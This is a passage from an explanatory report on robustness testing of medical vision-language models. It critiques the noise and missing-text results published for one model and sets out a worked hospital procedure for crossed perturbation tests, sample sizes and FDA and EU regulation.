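*Masked Vision and Language Pre-training with Unimodal and Multimodal Contrastive Losses* (2023) gives somewhat different figures, 62.6% for MEVF and 72.7% for CPRD, but these are still much lower. The best overall score on VQA-RAD among the published methods compared in *QCAP-VQA* (2026) is 77.0%, so an accuracy of 83.2% would put CPRD ahead of all of them.

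Filvantorkaman and Piri may have retrained the older models with better components, or they may have counted only closed questions. Chen and colleagues report 77.2% for MEVF and 77.9% for CPRD on closed questions, close to the scores in the perturbation test, but BAN's 72.1% matches less closely.

### A difference of eleven questions

VQA-RAD has 451 test questions, according to *Multi-modal Pre-training for Medical Vision-language Understanding and Generation* (2023), so Robust-MMR's drop of 4.8 points is about 22 questions. That is 2.4 points, or about 11 questions, smaller than CPRD's drop.

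If 10% of Robust-MMR's answers switched between right and wrong, the 95% interval for its drop would run from about 1.9 to 7.7 points. If the same share of CPRD's answers switched, and the two models' changes were unrelated, the difference between their drops would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Chance could then explain the whole difference, as well as the differences from BAN and MEVF. The margins would be narrower if the models tended to fail on the same questions. They would be wider if many questions shared an image, which is likely because VQA-RAD has only 315 images.

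Training the same model again can also change its score. *UnICLAM* (2022) lists one version of MEVF at 66.1% ± 1.7 on VQA-RAD, apparently the spread between runs. Filvantorkaman and Piri may have averaged several runs, though they don't say so. One run on 451 questions can't produce their score of 80.4%, because 362 right answers give 80.3% and 363 give 80.5%.

There is stronger evidence that Robust-MMR is more accurate on perturbed inputs. It beats CPRD by 4.6 points on VQA-RAD, 5.4 on SLAKE and 7.2 on VQA-2019. But a model can be more accurate on perturbed inputs because it is more accurate in general.

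### Training on the test's own perturbations

Robust-MMR was pre-trained with noise and truncated text and then tested with both. Imam and colleagues forbid this in MediMeta-C, where models may train only on clean images, because a model might otherwise do well by having adapted to the particular corruptions in the benchmark.

In *Kvasir-VQA-x1* (2025), a study of questions about images from inside the digestive tract, models trained on altered images did about equally well on original and altered validation images. Scores that compare the wording of answers often differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. Models trained only on the original images did slightly but consistently worse on the altered ones.

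Training on noise is a sensible way to prepare a model for noisy images, and a hospital may benefit from it. But the result is not good evidence of how the model handles other kinds of change. In the study by Di Salvo and colleagues, the benefit fell by more than half when the test used a group of corruptions left out of training. Filvantorkaman and Piri could have checked for a similar drop by pre-training one version without noise and then testing it on noise.

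They acknowledge that their synthetic perturbations and dataset splits "may not fully capture the complexity of real-world clinical variation", and suggest testing on data from several centres, with the scanner and institution recorded. Their results are consistent with the idea that training on noisy images and truncated text helps a model handle them, but are weak evidence that the model would do well at another hospital.

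### Why test the combinations?

A model may compensate for a noisy image by relying on the note, and for a missing note by relying on the image. Such a model would do well on separate tests of noise and missing text but fail when both happen at once. To detect this, testers need a crossed design, which pairs every noise level with every version of the text and uses the same cases throughout.

*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) applied such a design to 1,500 questions about everyday photographs. It used five kinds of image damage and five kinds of text error, each at four strengths, which gave 20 image-only tests, 20 text-only tests and 400 combinations per question. The text errors were typing mistakes and similar faults, not truncation. The software never edited negations, numbers or words for direction, and two people who checked 300 altered questions found that all had kept their meaning.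 A hospital that adds typing errors to its own test also needs to protect words like "no" and "left".

Qwen2.5-VL, one of the four models, answered 540 questions correctly in the clean test and in all 40 tests that applied a single change. It got 28.7% of these questions wrong under at least one combination of changes. The newer Qwen3-VL got 25.8% wrong out of the 658 questions it had answered correctly in the clean and single-change tests. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL gave the right answer, "Black", when the image was mildly blurred and when the question had a few wrong characters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

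These percentages sound more alarming than the average failure rate. Qwen2.5-VL answered only about 0.5% of the combinations wrong on these questions. Each question was tested 400 times with combined damage but only 40 times with one kind of damage. Another 400 tests of image damage alone might also have found failures, so the figures don't measure how much of the problem comes from combining the two kinds of damage.

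Random variation between runs is not the main explanation for the failures. When Wan and Wang repeated the combinations that the Qwen models had failed, about 90% failed again, whereas only 0.3% to 0.6% of comparable combinations that had passed the first time failed when repeated.

Testing only the strongest damage missed some of these problems. Among questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14.1% failed another combination with Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% with Qwen3-VL. One reason is that the software drew the damage separately at each strength, so a milder text error could fall on a more important word. A hospital should test typical damage as well as severe damage.

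### Intended use and local measurements

Suppose a hospital wants to use a vision-language model on chest radiographs like the one in the running case. It first writes down the intended use. The model receives the radiograph and referral note for an adult in the emergency department and answers the question "Is there a pleural effusion on the left?" A Yes moves the patient up the radiologist's reading list, while a No or an abstention leaves the order unchanged.

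This description determines much of the test. A missed effusion only delays the reading, so the hospital may accept more errors than it would from a model that sends patients home. The description should also say whether the model receives images before or after the radiographer rejects unusable ones. If it receives them before, the test should include the rejected images.

Next, the hospital examines 1,000 consecutive cases. Staff can estimate noise from the standard deviation of the grey levels in a small area that should be uniform, using the same part of the body and the same processing each time. In this invented example, the median noise is 6 grey levels, and the noisiest 5% of radiographs have 12 or more. The referral note is complete in 72% of cases, cut off by a field-length limit in 18% and missing in 10%.

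Archived radiographs already contain noise. If the testers choose well-exposed ones with noise of 4 grey levels as the clean inputs, they need to add less than the target amount, because the variances of independent noise add up:

added noise = √(target² − existing²)

For typical noise, the testers add √(6² − 4²), or about 4.5 grey levels, and for severe noise √(12² − 4²), or about 11.3. Adding the full 6 grey levels for typical noise would give a total of 7.2, a fifth more than intended. If the raw detector data are available, they should add the noise there, where its strength can vary with the local photon count.

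The testers cut the shortened note to the hospital's own field limit. For the absent note, they send whatever the hospital's software sends when the field is empty, such as a blank or "N/A". They keep the question complete in every version.

File names and other metadata should not reveal which version a model has received. When Khoramfar and colleagues reordered brain MRI slices, they removed the original metadata and labelled the slices only by their position in the new order.

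### Nine versions of each case

Three noise levels and three versions of the note give nine combinations. The table shows invented accuracies for the same cases in all nine.

| Noise | Full note | Shortened note | No note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 92% | 91% | 88% |
| Typical | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Severe | 86% | 81% | 70% |

Severe noise alone costs 6 points, and removing the note alone costs 4. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy with both would be 82%. It is actually 70%, so the combination costs 12 points more than the separate losses predict. This excess is the interaction:

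interaction = accuracy with noise only + accuracy with no note only − clean accuracy − accuracy with both

With the figures above, this is 86 + 88 − 92 − 70 = 12 points. For typical noise without a note, it is 91 + 88 − 92 − 85 = 2 points. A test like the one for Robust-MMR would show only the fall from 92% to 70%, so readers could not tell whether severe noise alone had caused it.

Software can calculate an interval by applying the same formula to each case, scoring a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the result is 1 in 18% of cases, −1 in 6% and 0 in the rest, 400 cases give a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points. But 400 cases would often be too few to detect an interaction of 2 points.

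In another version of the case, testers could delete the same amount of irrelevant text instead, to check whether a drop in performance comes from the missing information or from the shorter text.

The hospital also needs to count how often the faults coincide. Suppose it takes 10,000 radiographs a year, of which 5% have severe noise and 10% have no note. If the two faults are unrelated, 50 radiographs have both. If patients who need a bedside radiograph often arrive without a note, the number could be 300. If the model is 70% accurate on radiographs with both faults, it would give 15 wrong answers a year in the first case and 90 in the second.

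### Readers, real faults and abstention

To find out whether severe noise leaves enough evidence to judge a case, the hospital asks radiologists to read a sample from each severe-noise combination. No radiologist sees the same patient twice. The model should abstain on the cases they find impossible to judge.

Suppose the radiologists read 100 cases with severe noise and no note, and judge 30 of them unanswerable. The model's responses could look like this:

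| Response | 70 answerable cases | 30 unanswerable cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 54 | – |
| Wrong answer | 6 | – |
| Answer without sufficient evidence | – | 10 |
| Abstention | 10 | 20 |

In this sample, 16 patients received an answer that was wrong or lacked enough evidence. A limit on the number of such answers should be set before the test.

Testers can check the artificial noise against real poor-quality images. When a radiographer rejects an underexposed radiograph and takes another, the hospital has two images of the same patient taken minutes apart, and radiologists can use the second to label both. The testers add noise to the second image until it matches the first, then compare the model's answers on the artificially noisy images with its answers on the rejected ones. If the model is right on 71 of 80 artificially noisy images but only 60 of the 80 real ones, the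 artificial noise is too easy. Before drawing that conclusion, they should check that the patients did not move or breathe differently between the two exposures.

Collecting 80 such pairs may take a while, because most departments reject many more radiographs for positioning than for exposure. The hospital should also collect some radiographs with positioning faults, since none of its nine versions simulates them.

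### Sample size and acceptable loss

Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should decide how large a loss in performance it would accept. If 10% of patients have an effusion, a 5-percentage-point loss of sensitivity means 5 more missed effusions per 1,000 patients. The hospital might accept this for a model that only reorders the reading list.

A model should pass only if the upper end of the 95% interval for its loss is below the limit. If the limit is 5 points, a drop of 4.8 points like Robust-MMR's would fail, because its interval would reach about 7.7. A score that is "not significantly different" from the clean score could fail for the same reason.

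The number of patients with an effusion that the test needs is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / (m − d)²

Here, s is the share of answers that switch between right and wrong, d is the true loss and m is the largest acceptable loss. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 95% interval and an 80% chance that a sufficiently good model will pass. If 10% of answers switch and the true loss is 1 point, the test needs about 490 patients with an effusion when m is 5 points and about 97 when m is 10 points.

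The hospital needs a similar number of patients without an effusion to measure specificity. With 490 patients in each group and nine versions of each case, it has to run the model 8,820 times. These runs cost little compared with paying radiologists to read every version, so the radiologists read only a sample.

With so many combinations, some results will look good or bad by chance. The hospital can choose one combination in advance as the main test, such as typical noise with a shortened note, and set separate limits on wrong answers for the severe combinations. It should also record the model version, the prompt and the random seeds. Anyone who changes the prompt after seeing the results needs new cases for the final test.

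### From the test to live data

Passing this test would show that the model can handle two known faults. Before using the model, the hospital also needs external validation on its own unaltered cases.

After that, the model can run silently on live data. It receives every new radiograph and note, but no doctor sees its answers. The hospital later compares those answers with the radiologists' reports. This can reveal faults that a prepared dataset lacks, such as images that arrive late or notes attached to the wrong examination. It also shows how often the model abstains in practice.

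If the emergency department takes 60 radiographs a day and 10% show an effusion, collecting 490 effusions takes about 82 days. The hospital could look for technical faults within the first week, but an early estimate of sensitivity would be very imprecise. Radiologists' reports can be wrong, so a second reader should check the cases where the report and the model disagree, and some where they agree.

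The hospital should repeat the crossed test whenever the supplier changes the model. Nine versions are few enough to repeat in full, but a hospital that tests many more kinds of fault could use earlier failures to choose the most useful cases and combinations. Wan and Wang ranked combinations by how often they had made other models fail. With the first 25 combinations on that list, they found about 80% of the questions on which the Qwen models were vulnerable, compared with 65% to 68% when they tested the strongest damage first.

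### Regulations and guidelines

Software that supports clinical decisions can fall outside US rules for medical devices, but not if it analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restated this condition in guidance of 6 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The model in this example would therefore probably count as a device.

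The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled device software is a draft from January 2025. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, describes it as covering a device's design, development, deployment and maintenance, and the evidence manufacturers should submit before selling it. MedTech Dive reports that the head of the FDA's device centre said in April 2026 that the agency still planned to issue a final version. MedTech Dive also notes that training data must reflect the patients for whom the device is intended. The FDA has put the final version on its agenda's B-list, which is for guidance it will publish if it has the resources. FDA guidance is not binding even when final.

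The FDA has finalized a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Under such a plan, a manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make to its AI software and the tests it will run on each new version. A crossed test with fixed limits could be one of those tests.

The rules for generative AI, which includes models that write their answers, are less settled. On 18 August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper classifies risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The same two factors could help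 a hospital set its acceptable loss. American and British regulators were still discussing suitable rules in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Noisy images and missing notes count as such problems, but the article doesn't set a noise level, test or pass mark. Manufacturers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

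These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements, the *National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk systems. In the meantime, the existing law on medical devices continues to apply.

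The FUTURE-AI guideline, which an international group of experts published in the *BMJ* in 2025, is voluntary and closer to the procedure above. It advises developers to identify the variations a medical AI system will encounter in use, train the system on data that reflect them, and test its robustness against them. It lets the people who run the test decide how strong the perturbations should be and how much performance loss is acceptable.
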